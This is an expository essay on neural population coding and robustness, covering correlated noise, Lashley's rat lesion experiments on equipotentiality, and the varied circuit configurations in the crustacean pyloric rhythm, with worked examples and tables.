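If the neurons are independent, losing half of a group of 100 doubles the variance of their average. If the correlation ρ between neurons is 0.2, the same loss raises the variance only from 0.208σ² to 0.216σ², or about 4%, because most of the neurons were adding little precision. Even an unlimited number of these correlated neurons would be no more precise than five independent ones.

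Single neurons often detect subtle changes in a stimulus about as well as a trained observer does, although an observer whose brain averages over many neurons should do far better. Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994), in *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, proposed that noise shared between neurons could explain this. At a correlation of 0.2, averaging over any number of neurons is at most 2.2 times as precise as using one.

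### Which shared noise does the damage?

The formula assumes that all the neurons respond to the signal in the same way and that the brain simply averages them. Without those assumptions, correlated noise can be harmless or even useful.

Two neurons might each have a noise variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.2 between their noise. If a change in the stimulus raises both rates by 1, adding the rates gives a signal of 2 with a noise variance of 2.4. The variance would be 2 if the noise were independent, so the correlation makes the change harder to detect. If the change instead raises one rate by 1 and lowers the other by 1, the brain can subtract them. The signal is still 2, but subtraction cancels some of the shared noise, so the variance is only 1.6.

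A neuron that doesn't respond to the stimulus at all can help for the same reason. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* (Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki, 2026) points out that if such a neuron shares noise with a responsive one, a reader can use its activity to estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the responsive neuron's signal. When the noise in the two neurons has a correlation of 0.8, the pair is 2.8 times as informative as the responsive neuron alone. A search for tuned neurons would miss the unresponsive one because its tuning curve is flat.

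In *Information-limiting correlations*, Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2014) identified the kind of shared noise that no decoder can remove, which they called differential correlations. For each pair of neurons, this noise is proportional to the product of the slopes of their tuning curves, so it changes the whole population's activity exactly as a small change in the stimulus would. If noise in the eye makes a line tilted at 20 degrees produce the activity normally produced by one at 21 degrees, later neurons cannot distinguish the two. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* (2018) explains that this could easily happen in the cortex, because its neurons receive their input from a smaller population and inherit that population's noise along with its signal.

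Neuroscientists often express the resulting limit in Fisher information, which measures how well a reader could tell apart two nearly identical stimuli. Its inverse is the variance of the best estimate. If I₀ is the information the population would carry without differential correlations, and ε is the variance they add, then

I = I₀ / (1 + εI₀)

This can never exceed 1/ε. Suppose the unavoidable error has a standard deviation of 2 degrees, so that ε is 4. With enough neurons to reduce the remaining error to 1 degree, the total error is 2.24 degrees. Adding neurons until the remaining error is 0.1 degrees, which increases I₀ a hundredfold, reduces the total only to 2.00 degrees.

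How much correlated noise harms a population code depends partly on how information is measured. *Strong, but not weak, noise correlations are beneficial for population coding* (2024) describes a simulation of two neurons with differential correlations. Stronger correlations always lowered the Fisher information, which reflects how well neighbouring stimuli can be told apart, but increasingly raised the mutual information, which covers the whole range of stimuli.

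### How much do more neurons add?

Moreno-Bote and colleagues expected differential correlations to be very small and hidden among larger, harmless ones. Researchers have therefore looked for them indirectly, by measuring whether information levels off as they include more neurons.

In *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021) recorded between 273 and 386 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex of four mice while striped patterns drifted in eight directions. Each additional neuron contributed less information about the direction than the one before. When the researchers shuffled the trials separately for each neuron, which destroys the noise neurons share but keeps their tuning, information grew linearly with the number of neurons. They then fitted a formula with an upper limit to the original data and extrapolated, predicting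 that tens of thousands of neurons would hold 95% of the information in an area that has hundreds of thousands. The rest would add little because, although most neurons carried information about the stimulus, it was largely the same information.

Moosavi and colleagues dispute the limit. They reanalysed recordings of 17,631 to 21,469 neurons in each of five mice viewing stripes tilted between 43 and 47 degrees. Some large patterns of shared noise overlapped with the signal, but not enough to cap the information. In one mouse, they estimated that information would keep growing without limit, roughly as the square root of the number of neurons, so doubling the population would add about 43%. They also tested a method used in an earlier report of a limit, and it wrongly found a limit in simulated data that had none.

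The two accounts imply very different effects from losing many neurons. Suppose an area has 300,000 neurons and any 30,000 of them hold 95% of the maximum information. Under the formula that Kafashan and colleagues fitted, losing a random half of the area would reduce the information by about half a percentage point. Under the square-root rule, it would remove about 30%. The difference hardly matters for the loss of a single neuron, which would remove less than a thousandth of one per cent under either account.

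The larger recordings favour Moosavi and colleagues, who are right that a good fit to a limited sample cannot establish a ceiling. But their conclusion also extends a pattern beyond the recorded neurons, and the two studies used different stimuli. Information in a real brain could not grow forever because, as they acknowledge, the cortex cannot have more information about an image than the retina supplies. They agree with Moreno-Bote and colleagues about what would cause a ceiling if there were one. Moosavi and colleagues extended the original proof, which covered only certain kinds of noise, to any case in which information rises towards a limit as researchers sample more neurons from a fixed population.

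### Decoding a signal is not the same as using it

All these results concern what a researcher could work out from the neurons. A population can contain information that the rest of the brain does not use, just as a barometer contains information about a storm without affecting it. The success of the population vector therefore does not establish that the brain computes anything like it.

In 2000, Emanuel Todorov offered another explanation, that cells in the motor cortex activate groups of muscles directly. A muscle's force depends on its length and how fast that length is changing, so the brain has to adjust its commands to the arm's position and speed. The cells' combined activity would then correlate with the hand's movement even if no cell represented the direction of that movement. Critics replied that his model of muscle was too simple, but a more detailed model gave similar predictions.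 Scott (2000), in *Population vectors and motor cortex*, asked whether the population vector was a neural code or an "epiphenomenon", meaning a by-product of activity that serves some other purpose.

Researchers found more direct evidence against the population vector in monkeys reaching in a horizontal plane. The vector consistently deviated from the direction of the hand because the cells' preferred directions were unevenly spread. The unevenness matched variations in the power required from the shoulder and elbow, as one might expect if the cells controlled muscles. The monkeys still reached their targets, so they could not have relied on the vector to point directly at the targets.

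Naselaris, Merchant and colleagues (2006), a team that included Georgopoulos, responded with a much larger sample in *Large-Scale Organization of Preferred Directions in the Motor Cortex*. They analysed 1,139 cells from four monkeys that reached freely in three dimensions. They argued that tests in a plane can mislead, because they measure only the projection of a cell's preferred direction onto that plane, and many three-dimensional directions have the same projection. In three dimensions, the cells covered every direction, but more of them preferred reaches straight ahead and, to a lesser extent, back towards the body. In simulations, this unevenness produced an average error of about 12 degrees, regardless of the number of cells. It may also explain much of the 14.6-degree error in the 1988 study. Georgopoulos and colleagues had estimated that random variation would move the vector more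 than 10.6 degrees from its average direction only 5% of the time, so chance alone was unlikely to produce a typical error that large.

Naselaris and colleagues considered the 12-degree error fairly small, and noted that reading the cells in a way that corrects for the uneven spread of their preferred directions would eliminate it. This is a good defence of the claim that the population carries precise information about direction, but a weaker one of the population vector itself, because a brain that made the correction would not simply be adding up the cells' votes. Their results suggest that if the brain does simply add up the votes, monkeys should reach more accurately forwards and backwards than in most other directions. When they wrote, nobody had tested this in monkeys whose cells' preferred directions were known.

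### Silencing part of the population

An experimenter can learn whether the brain uses a population of neurons by changing the population's activity and checking whether behaviour changes as predicted. Lee, Rohrer and Sparks did this for saccades, the rapid jumps the eyes make from one target to another, in *Population coding of saccadic eye movements by neurons in the superior colliculus* (1988). The superior colliculus, in the midbrain, contains a map of saccades in which each place corresponds to a particular direction and size. Before every saccade, a broad patch of the map becomes active, including many cells whose preferred movement differs somewhat from the one the eyes are about to make.

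The brain might add these cells' contributions or average them. Suppose three groups of cells are equally active before each saccade. One group prefers the correct size, another prefers a size 2 degrees smaller, and the third prefers a size 2 degrees larger. If the brain adds the contributions, assume that each group contributes a third of its preferred size, so that the total is correct when all three are working. Now suppose the group that prefers 10 degrees is silenced.

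| Distance to target | Saccade if the brain averages | Saccade if the brain adds |
|---|---|---|
| 8° | 7° | 4.7° |
| 10° | 10° | 6.7° |
| 12° | 13° | 8.7° |

If the brain adds the cells' contributions, all three saccades should fall short. If it averages them, the eyes should land correctly on the 10-degree target, undershoot the nearer one and overshoot the farther one, so that every error is away from the saccade for which the silenced cells fire most. If it follows only the most active cells, silencing this group should not affect saccades to the nearer and farther targets, provided that the cells for the correct saccade size are the most active.

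Lee and colleagues temporarily inactivated a small part of the colliculus in monkeys and found the pattern that averaging predicts. Saccades to the target at the centre of the inactivated region stayed accurate, although they were slower. Saccades to other targets shifted in both direction and size, away from the movement that the inactivated cells preferred.

This is much stronger evidence than successful decoding, because losing some neurons' contributions changed where the eyes went. It does not prove that the brain calculates an exact average. Under a rival proposal, vector summation with saturation, the brain adds contributions only up to a ceiling, and the result can resemble an average when activity is high enough to reach that ceiling.

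The experiment also shows that silencing a group of cells and testing only the movement it prefers can hide what the group does. Here, the eyes would still have landed on the target, and an experimenter who measured only accuracy would have concluded that the cells were unnecessary. The errors appeared in movements to neighbouring targets, where the silenced cells had been balancing the contributions of cells on the other side.

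## What did brain lesions show about where functions reside?

Lee and colleagues briefly silenced a small patch of the brain and measured a simple movement. Earlier researchers used a cruder method on a harder problem, destroying parts of the cortex (the brain's outer layer) to find out where an animal stores what it has learned.

In 1902 the American psychologist Shepherd Ivory Franz trained cats to escape from a puzzle box and then removed parts of their cortex. According to W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate*, the cats lost the habit after damage to the front of the cortex but not after damage elsewhere. Some of them quickly relearned the escape, however, so other parts of the brain must have been able to support it. Franz later taught his surgical methods to Karl Lashley, who spent more than thirty years searching for where the brain stores memories.

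### Lashley's mazes

Lashley published his best-known experiments in *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* (1929). He removed different amounts of cortex from rats and counted their wrong turns in mazes with one, three or eight dead ends. Some rats learned a maze only after the operation, so their errors measured how well the remaining brain could learn. Others learned it beforehand, so their errors after the operation measured how much they had retained.

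Thomas (1970), in *Mass Function and Equipotentiality*, describes how Lashley tested retention in rats. The rats ran five trials a day until they made ten perfect runs in a row. After a ten-day break they had to reach the same standard again, and then Lashley operated. Ten days later he retrained them until they met the standard or had made 150 runs.

Rats that had lost more cortex made more errors. In *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*, Lashley and Wiley later reported correlations between lesion size and learning performance of 0.86 in the maze with eight dead ends, 0.65 with three and 0.30 with one. The site of the damage seemed to matter much less. When Lashley grouped the rats by the area he had damaged, the groups differed from equality by only 13% on average.

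He drew two principles from these results. Mass action means that performance of a complex function declines with the amount of tissue lost. Equipotentiality means that any intact part can carry out the function of the missing parts, so the site of the loss does not matter.

Lashley did not apply the principles to everything the cortex does. Of the 22 correlations that Lashley and Wiley collected from earlier lesion studies, 13 were above 0.50 but six were below 0.10. One of those six concerned pattern vision, which depended on a particular area in an all-or-nothing way.

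In *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior* (1930), Lashley used the maze results to attack the theory that a habit consists of fixed connections between particular neurons, like the wires between two telephones. He had also cut the connections between cortical areas without removing much tissue, and had rarely seen any symptoms. The most capable rat he ever studied had a cortex that he had divided along the whole length of each hemisphere. He acknowledged that the cells responsible for a habit might simply be "widely and uniformly scattered", but he preferred the more radical view that memory is a property of the total mass of tissue.

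### A larger test

Lashley and Wiley repeated the work in 1933 with 127 operated rats and 60 intact ones. To limit their own influence on the results, they recorded errors automatically and mapped each lesion without looking at the rat's training record. They eventually trained nearly all the rats in the same maze, which had eight dead ends. Of the operated rats, 47 failed to master it within the 100-run limit.

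| Cortex destroyed | Average errors while learning |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| Under 10% | 53 |
| 10–19% | 143 |
| 20–29% | 293 |
| 30–39% | 449 |
| 40–49% | 964 |

The last figure is unreliable because few rats had lesions that large. The curve that best fitted the data was

E = 38.39 e^(0.0698L)

where E is the number of errors and L is the percentage of cortex destroyed. On this curve, errors double with roughly every ten percentage points of cortex lost, from 38 with no damage to 155 at 20% and 626 at 40%. Lashley and Wiley attached no significance to its exact form, but they found no amount of cortex that a rat could lose without cost. In the hundred-vote example, by contrast, the first 29 losses made no difference to the output.

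Lashley and Wiley also compared 51 rats whose damage lay mainly in one of four areas and averaged about 16% of the cortex. Rats with damage to the motor, touch and visual areas made about 154, 173 and 157 errors, while those with damage to the auditory area made only 92. They called their evidence on exact equipotentiality "inconclusive".

The evidence was weaker than the similar averages suggest. The motor and visual groups differed by only about three errors, but they contained just 11 and 13 rats, and scores varied widely within each group. Based on the reported spread, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 170 errors either way. Even if one area had been twice as important as the other, the experiment might well have missed it.

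Lashley reviewed his life's work in 1950 in *In Search of the Engram*. An engram is the physical trace of a memory. According to *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001), he concluded that a memory is distributed within a functional area of the cortex rather than stored as an isolated connection between an input and an output.

### Is a maze one task or many?

The psychologist Walter Hunter objected in 1930 that a maze is a poor test of equipotentiality. A rat can find its way by sight, touch, smell and the sense of its own movements. If different parts of the cortex handle different cues, a larger lesion will leave the rat with fewer cues it can use, and performance will decline with lesion size even though each part has a specific function.

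Lashley replied that depriving rats of a sense harmed their maze learning much less than destroying the corresponding area of cortex. Later researchers found the same in an eight-arm maze. Rats that lost their eyes did slightly worse than intact rats, whereas rats that lost the visual areas of the cortex did very badly, whether or not they still had their eyes.

This is a good answer to the claim that the visual cortex helps in a maze only by supplying sight. But it doesn't establish equipotentiality, because the visual cortex could have another specialised role, such as keeping track of places. Hunter's argument requires only that several localised areas contribute, whether or not they are sensory.

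### Three brains with the same curve

A smooth curve cannot settle the dispute. Suppose, for example, that a maze has 20 junctions and the cortex has 20 patches of equal size.

In a diffuse brain, every patch helps at every junction, and each lost patch adds five percentage points to the chance of a wrong turn there. A rat that loses five patches has a 25% chance of a wrong turn at each of the 20 junctions, so it averages five wrong turns per run.

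In a localised brain, each patch stores the correct turn for one junction in a maze and does nothing else. A rat that loses five patches, whichever five they are, goes wrong at five junctions.

In a third brain, five critical patches store four junctions each, and the other fifteen are not used for the maze. If the lesions fall at random, rats that lose five patches lose 1.25 critical ones on average, so they again make five errors on average.

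| Patches removed | Diffuse brain, average errors | One junction per patch | Five critical patches, average errors | Five critical patches, possible errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 or 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 to 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 to 20 |

A plot of average errors against lesion size would show the same line for all three brains. The second brain would even pass a test for equipotentiality based on total errors, although none of its patches could perform another's function. To distinguish it from the diffuse brain, an experimenter would have to record where in the maze the rat went wrong. The experimenter could identify the third brain from the variation between rats. Among those that lost five patches, about 19% would make no errors and about 7% would make at least twelve.

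Lashley and Wiley's rats varied a great deal in performance. Two that had each lost about 25% of the cortex made 17 and 874 errors in the shared maze. The site of the damage does not easily explain this variation, because for almost every rat that did surprisingly well, Lashley and Wiley could find another that had a practically identical lesion and did poorly.

They considered whether different rats solved the maze with different parts of the cortex, but found no direct evidence for it. If so, the same lesion would disable one rat and spare another. The cortex would then look equipotential when results were averaged over many rats, even if it were not equipotential in any of them.

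### Small lesions in different places

A better test is to keep lesions small and similar in size while varying their location. Thomas found some evidence of this kind in Lashley's own retention data. Five rats that had lost between 9.7% and 11% of the cortex, all towards the back in the parietal and occipital regions, made significantly more errors after surgery than before. Among rats with slightly larger lesions, those with parietal damage also did worse after surgery, but the four with little or no damage to the parieto-occipital region did not. Four rats are too few to establish that damage elsewhere was harmless.

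In *The effects of lesions in the frontal or posterior association cortex*, Thomas and Weir (1975) tested 22 rats in one of Lashley's mazes. They removed a small piece of parietal cortex from six rats, a piece from the middle of the frontal cortex from six others, and the tip of the frontal cortex from five. The remaining five had surgery but lost no brain tissue. Rats in the first two groups remembered the maze less well after the operation. Rats that had lost the frontal tip showed no such decline, although their lesions were about as large as the parietal ones.

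Equipotentiality therefore fails for the kind of task that had seemed to support it best. The evidence still supports a weaker form of mass action. Thomas noted that rats in Lashley's study with less than 5% damage in the parieto-occipital region showed no deficit, and the deficits in the 1975 experiment were small compared with those of Lashley's rats with lesions above 15%, so the amount of tissue damaged mattered as well as the region. Maze running is also only one ability. Boyd and Thomas (1977), in *Posterior association cortex lesions in rats*, found that parietal lesions impaired it while temporal lesions impaired a different task, a pattern known as a double dissociation.

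### Selective losses in people

Some human cases are hard to reconcile with any interpretation of equipotentiality. In 1953 a surgeon treated Henry Molaison's epilepsy by removing much of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, from both sides of his brain. Molaison could still hold a conversation and remember much of his early life, but he could no longer form lasting memories of new events. He could learn some skills, such as tracing a shape while watching his hand in a mirror, without remembering that he had practised them. Damage to parts of the left hemisphere can disrupt speech or the understanding of speech, and damage to the underside of the visual cortex can leave people unable to see colour even though they still see shapes.

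These cases show that some parts of the brain are much harder to replace than others, but not that each part performs one function by itself. Frisch (2014), in *How cognitive neuroscience could be more biological*, takes up the argument of Kurt Goldstein, a neurologist who treated brain-injured soldiers during the First World War. Goldstein rarely saw an injury destroy one ability and leave all the others intact. The apparent deficit also depended on the test, since a patient who could not name an object in a picture might say the same word in conversation. Finding the damage that causes a symptom is therefore not the same as finding where the brain performs the function.

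### Keeping a function after a large loss

People can also lose a lot of brain tissue and keep abilities that seem to depend on it. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect an entire hemisphere to treat severe epilepsy, usually in children. Many of these patients can walk and talk afterwards, though they typically have a weak hand and lose half their field of view. Franz observed that young children with extensive damage to the left hemisphere often still acquired language normally.

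Slow damage can go unnoticed for years. Parkinson's disease kills neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger that helps control movement. By the time movement problems appear, about 30% to more than half of these neurons have died, depending on the estimate. Frisch describes slow-growing brain tumours that reach several centimetres across and are often noticed because of seizures rather than any loss of mental ability. As the tumour grows, even basic functions such as control of movement may shift to other tissue and can then survive the tumour's removal.

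Slow damage gives the remaining parts of the brain time to adjust, so these cases are weak evidence that the brain has a large surplus of neurons. Surviving dopamine neurons can release more dopamine, for example. An epileptic hemisphere may have worked badly for years before surgery, so the other may already have taken over some of its functions. If a healthy adult suddenly lost the same tissue, the effects could be far worse.

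### Tolerance and recovery

A system tolerates damage if it still works immediately afterwards with its remaining parts unchanged, as the hundred voting units do. It recovers if it fails at first and then regains the function. Recovery may involve relearning or a switch to another pathway, so only tolerance is direct evidence about how the intact system was organised.

Lashley's experiments could not separate the two because he waited ten days before testing retention, and retraining could continue for up to a month. Temporary silencing allows less time for such changes, but it has other problems.

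Recovery can also be fast. Frisch recounts the case of a soldier who lost the primary visual cortex on one side and was blind in half his visual field. His sharpest vision should have been at the edge of the remaining half, but it quickly moved towards the middle of that half without deliberate training. A zone of less sharp vision surrounded it, as in normal sight.

After a lesion, the brain can switch to a second pathway immediately if that pathway already works as well as the first. Sajid, Holmes and colleagues (2021), in *Simulating lesion-dependent functional recovery mechanisms*, give the example of reading aloud. A reader who can no longer recognise whole words may still be able to sound them out. If the reader has had less practice with this second route, performance will fall at first and then improve with experience.

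They simulated this with a model that was given one of five words and had to repeat it. The model had a main system and a less practised alternative. When they disconnected the main system completely, the model switched to the alternative. Partial damage to both systems did much more lasting harm, partly because the model then had difficulty identifying which one to use. Patients might not follow the same pattern, but if they do, the size of a lesion can be a poor guide to its effect, because a damaged pathway that stays in use may do more harm than one that is completely disconnected.

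Experiments on rats that learned to tell light from dark show that memory loss after a brain lesion can be misleading evidence that the destroyed tissue stored the memory. In results that Lashley and Wiley collected, the amount of visual cortex destroyed correlated strongly with how badly rats remembered the task if they had learned it before surgery (0.72). But it had almost no correlation with how well rats learned the task after surgery (0.08).

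*Sparing of a brightness habit in rats following visual decortication* reports evidence against that conclusion. After rats had learned a similar task, researchers removed their visual cortex and gave some of them low doses of amphetamine. The treated rats regained the habit more easily than the untreated ones. The drug did not help rats that had not learned the task before surgery, so it was not simply making them learn faster. Some trace of the original training must have survived outside the visual cortex, even though the untreated rats behaved as if the operation had erased it.

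## Can differently built circuits produce the same behaviour?

Lashley and Wiley wondered whether different rats had solved the maze with different parts of the cortex, but a rat's cortex has millions of neurons, too many for anyone to check. Crabs and lobsters have much smaller circuits, in which neuroscientists can identify and measure the same neuron in different animals. The best-known of these circuits controls part of the stomach. Its wiring diagram is the same in every animal of a species, but the strengths of its connections and the properties of its neurons can differ considerably between animals without much effect on behaviour.

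### The pyloric rhythm

The pyloric circuit drives muscles in the part of the stomach that filters food. In crabs it has 13 neurons, and its main groups fire bursts of spikes in a fixed order. A pacemaker group of one AB neuron and two PD neurons fires first, followed by the single LP neuron and then several PY neurons. In recordings from 99 lobsters, the cycle took about 1.5 seconds on average.

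The chemical synapses in this circuit are all inhibitory, so a burst in one neuron suppresses the neurons it connects to through them. The pacemaker's burst silences LP and PY. When the burst ends, both rebound and start firing. LP recovers sooner, partly because it receives mostly fast inhibition, whereas PY receives mostly slow inhibition, which takes longer to wear off. PY then inhibits LP, and the next pacemaker burst silences them both.

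The rhythm therefore depends on how strong the synapses are and on how each neuron behaves by itself. A neuron's own behaviour depends on its ion channels, pores that let electric current through its membrane. Each type of channel has a conductance, which measures how easily current flows through all the channels of that type. Neuroscientists also express the strength of a synapse as a conductance, often in nanosiemens (nS).

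### Twenty million simulated circuits

In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder used simulations to find out how precisely an animal must set these properties. They reduced the circuit to three model neurons, one each for the pacemaker group, LP and PY, connected by seven synapses.

They chose five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, each with a different mix of channels. This gave 150 combinations of neurons. Four of the synapses could have a strength of 0, 3, 10, 30 or 100 nS, and the three synapses onto PY could have any of these strengths or 1 nS. This gave 5⁴ × 6³ = 135,000 combinations of synapses. They simulated all 135,000 × 150 = 20,250,000 circuits.

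In 4,047,375 circuits, or 20%, the three neurons fired in the right order. To pass a stricter test, a circuit had to be within two standard deviations of the average for the 99 lobsters on each of 15 measures of the rhythm, such as the length of the cycle, the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total.

The successful circuits included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses could have any strength from 0 to 100 nS. The seventh, from LP to PY, was stronger than 3 nS in only 0.1% of the successful circuits and never stronger than 30 nS. This synapse is also weak in real animals.

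Some of this variety might be due to a lenient test, since the permitted cycle length ranged from 0.95 to 2.07 seconds. To check, Prinz and her colleagues chose a fast, a medium and a slow rhythm and kept only the circuits that came within 10% of one of these rhythms on every measure. Each group contained between 207 and 633 circuits, and most of the synapses still covered the full range of strengths. However, the three groups used different versions of the pacemaker, so the pacemaker largely determined the speed.

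The settings still matter. Almost 98% of the circuits failed the stricter test, and circuits with identical synapses could produce very different rhythms if their neurons differed. Each of the seven synapses was absent from some successful circuits, but removing one from a circuit that had it might still stop the rhythm, because the other settings would be suited to its presence. The simulations found alternatives that different animals might use, which doesn't show that any one animal has a spare route.

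### Do real animals vary as much?

A database of models shows which circuits would work, but not which ones animals have. Three years later, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues disputed in *Models wagging the dog* that neural systems had been shown to produce the same behaviour with completely different configurations. They questioned whether databases of models were suitable for testing whether neural systems do this, and concluded that the question remained open.

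Prinz and her colleagues were right to distinguish the two questions. The 2.2% figure doesn't measure how common a circuit is in nature, because it depends on which strengths the researchers chose to test. If they had also tested a strength of 300 nS and it had rarely worked, the percentage would have fallen without any change in the animals. Real circuits also have to keep working in the presence of neuromodulators, chemicals that alter the properties of neurons and synapses. The researchers acknowledged that this requirement might rule out many of their solutions.

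Measurements from real animals address part of the criticism. Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (*Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, 2002) reported three potassium conductances in the same identified neuron from 22 crabs. The highest value of each was 2.9 to 4.0 times the lowest. Marder (*Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, 2018) reports that many of the properties that matter to circuits in this part of the nervous system vary twofold to sixfold.

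These animals therefore probably do not build their circuits to a single, tightly controlled specification. But their circuits vary much less than the simulated ones, in which the strongest setting for a synapse was 33 times a setting of 3 nS. Some of the variation among the animals may also be measurement error. Real animals may use only a small part of the range that would work.

Three of the critics later studied a large set of recordings from one type of neuron. In *Probing the dynamics of identified neurons with a data-driven modeling approach* (2008), they reported that the neurons varied more when isolated than in the intact circuit. One would expect this if a circuit's output varies less than its parts, although isolating a neuron might also add variation.

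The output also varies somewhat between animals. *Output variability across animals and levels in a motor system* reports that each leech has its own pattern of activity in the circuit that controls the heartbeat, in the motor neurons and in the heart itself. The number of different circuits that count as producing "the same behaviour" therefore depends partly on how much variation in output we allow.

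### Why an average can mislead

When healthy animals differ, a model built from their average measurements can fail to reproduce their behaviour. Golowasch and colleagues showed how this can happen by simulating 2,000 neurons with randomly chosen values for five conductances. Of these, 164 fired one spike per burst, but a neuron with the average conductances of those 164 fired three.

To fire a second spike within a burst, the neuron needs enough sodium conductance to produce the spike and enough of a particular potassium conductance to recover from the first one. A neuron with too little of either fires only once. Many of the single-spike neurons had a high value of one and a low value of the other, so averaging their conductances produced a neuron with enough of both.

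The table shows three of their single-spike neurons, with conductances in millisiemens per square centimetre. As a simplification, suppose that a neuron fires more than once only if its sodium conductance is above 150 and its potassium conductance is above 30.

| | Sodium | Potassium | Spikes per burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron | 400 | 20 | One |
| Second neuron | 50 | 20 | One |
| Third neuron | 50 | 100 | One |
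| Average of the three | 167 | 47 | More than one |

Reporting the spread along with the average would not solve the problem. When Golowasch and colleagues built 500 more neurons with values within about one standard deviation of the average, only 28% fired single spikes. Measuring sodium in one set of cells and potassium in another would not help either, because researchers can see how the two are related only by measuring both in the same cell.

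Averages sometimes work. For neurons that fired two or more spikes per burst, a model built from each group's average fired the right number of spikes. An average fails when it falls outside the region of working solutions, and researchers cannot tell whether it does without knowing the shape of that region.

Comparisons between groups can mislead for a similar reason. In *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, Bernard (2023) imagines three measurements of the brain that place everyone with normal vision somewhere on the surface of a sphere. Healthy people cluster near the north pole and people with epilepsy near the south pole. The group averages differ greatly, even though vision is normal in both groups. The difference might reflect changes that compensated for the effects of epilepsy.

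The same applies to the average effect of an intervention. Bernard gives the example of a drug that blocks one type of channel. If it stops the rhythm in half the animals and does nothing in the other half, the average reduction is 50%, which no animal shows. The average effect of a lesion can hide the same kind of difference.

### What working circuits have in common

If neither one circuit nor the average is representative, researchers can study the whole set of working circuits and look for what they share. The weak synapse from LP to PY is a simple example, since nearly every working circuit has it. More often the shared feature is a relationship between several settings, which researchers can miss if they examine each setting separately.

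Suppose a rhythm needs two opposing conductances to be equal, and each can have any whole-number value from 1 to 10. Each conductance varies tenfold across the working circuits, so neither looks important. But if we choose the two values independently, only one choice in ten will work. With five such pairs, the proportion falls to one in 100,000.

Gonçalves, Lueckmann and colleagues (2020), in *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*, trained an artificial neural network on simulated pyloric circuits to estimate which combinations of conductances could have produced a rhythm recorded from a crab, without testing every combination. They used all 31 conductances in the three-neuron model, 24 in the neurons and seven in the synapses. They also found that most conductances could vary widely, but when they drew each one independently from its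 own range of plausible values, the resulting circuits rarely produced the rhythm.

They then fixed 29 of the conductances and varied the other two. Only a narrow set of combinations worked, and a change in one conductance often required a particular change in the other. In all three model neurons, for example, a fast potassium conductance and another conductance, called H, had to rise or fall together. Earlier experiments had found the same relationship in real PD and LP neurons, where artificially increasing the fast potassium current led to a compensating increase in the H current. This suggests that the model captured a relationship that real neurons maintain, at least for this pair.

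Gonçalves and colleagues found a path of intermediate settings between two very different circuits along which the rhythm barely changed. An animal could in principle move gradually from one circuit to the other without losing the rhythm. When the researchers moved off the path in the most sensitive direction, the rhythm soon broke down. The circuit therefore tolerated large changes in some combinations of settings but was very sensitive to small changes in others.

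Researchers still have to work out what the shared relationships do. In *Dimensionality reduction of neuronal degeneracy reveals two interfering physiological mechanisms*, Fyon, Franci and colleagues (2024) looked for the main patterns of variation among working models of two very different neurons, one from the crustacean stomach and one that releases dopamine. A few patterns accounted for more than 80% of the variation, but each involved many types of ion channel, and the important channels often differed between the two neurons.

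The researchers explained the largest pattern of variation by relating it to how the neurons work. The pattern was close to scaling every conductance up or down by the same factor. Scaling leaves the ratios between conductances unchanged, so the neuron keeps its firing pattern, but higher conductances make it respond less to input from other cells. Most of the remaining variation consisted of changes in the ratios whose effects on firing cancelled out. A list of important channels would have left out both explanations and would not have applied to the second neuron.

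### Similar rhythms that break down differently

Researchers select the members of such a family under one set of conditions, so they must test the members under other conditions to learn whether they are interchangeable.

In *Differential resilience to perturbation*, Marder reports that crabs cope well with large changes in temperature, acidity and potassium. Differences between animals appear only under extreme changes, which cause the rhythm to "crash".

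Gorur-Shandilya, Cronin and colleagues catalogued these breakdowns in recordings from 426 crabs (*Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, 2022). They divided the recordings into 94,844 20-second segments, used software to place similar spike patterns close together on a map, and sorted the map by eye into 12 kinds of activity. Extreme heat, extreme acidity or alkalinity, and high potassium all made the regular rhythm less common. In some segments LP missed cycles, in others it fell silent while PD kept bursting, and in others both neurons fired irregularly. Very acidic conditions could silence the circuit completely, but very alkaline ones never did.

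The researchers also cut off the circuit's supply of neuromodulators in 141 crabs. The proportion of segments with a regular rhythm fell by about 31 percentage points, and the response varied widely between animals. This fits the idea that different circuits can produce similar rhythms. However, the researchers recorded spikes rather than conductances, so the result does not establish which circuit differences were responsible. The experiments themselves may also have caused some of the variation. About a fifth of the segments were irregular even under normal conditions, and irregular activity was more common when researchers had inserted electrodes into the cells.

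Simulations can connect a breakdown to its cause because the conductances are known. In *Degeneracy in neuronal bifurcation landscapes*, Cafaro, Bernard and colleagues (2026) varied the sodium, potassium and chloride conductances of a model neuron and raised the potassium level outside it, as happens during a seizure. They compared three neurons. At a low potassium level, the first two responded alike to a pulse of current, while the third responded differently. At a higher level, the second and third burst in the same way, and the first responded differently.

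Cafaro and colleagues also measured each neuron's resilience, the potassium level at which it switched to a particular kind of activity. Some neurons went through the same sequence of changes but at different potassium levels. Raising the chloride conductance increased resilience the most, followed by raising the potassium conductance, while raising the sodium conductance slightly reduced it. They caution that this ranking depends on the model, which keeps the chloride concentration constant.

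Physical damage can also expose hidden differences. *Hidden synaptic differences in a neural circuit* reports that an injury impaired some animals' behaviour more than others', and attributes this to differences in their synapses. Lesion experiments usually compare groups of animals on the assumption that the same damage removes the same contribution from each. If the animals' circuits differed before the damage, variation in the results may be evidence about how those circuits work rather than noise.

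### Changing the synapses or the neurons

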